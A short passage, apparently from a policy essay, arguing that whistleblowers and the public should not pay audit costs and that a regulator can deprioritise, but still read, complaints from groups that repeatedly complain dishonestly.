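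Employees and members of the public should never have to pay any part of an audit's cost. Lying to a federal agency is already a crime in the US, which covers the worst cases. If a campaign group repeatedly made dishonest complaints, its complaints could lose priority for a year or two, a milder version of the test-ban treaty's suspension. The regulator should still read them, because the next one might be true.
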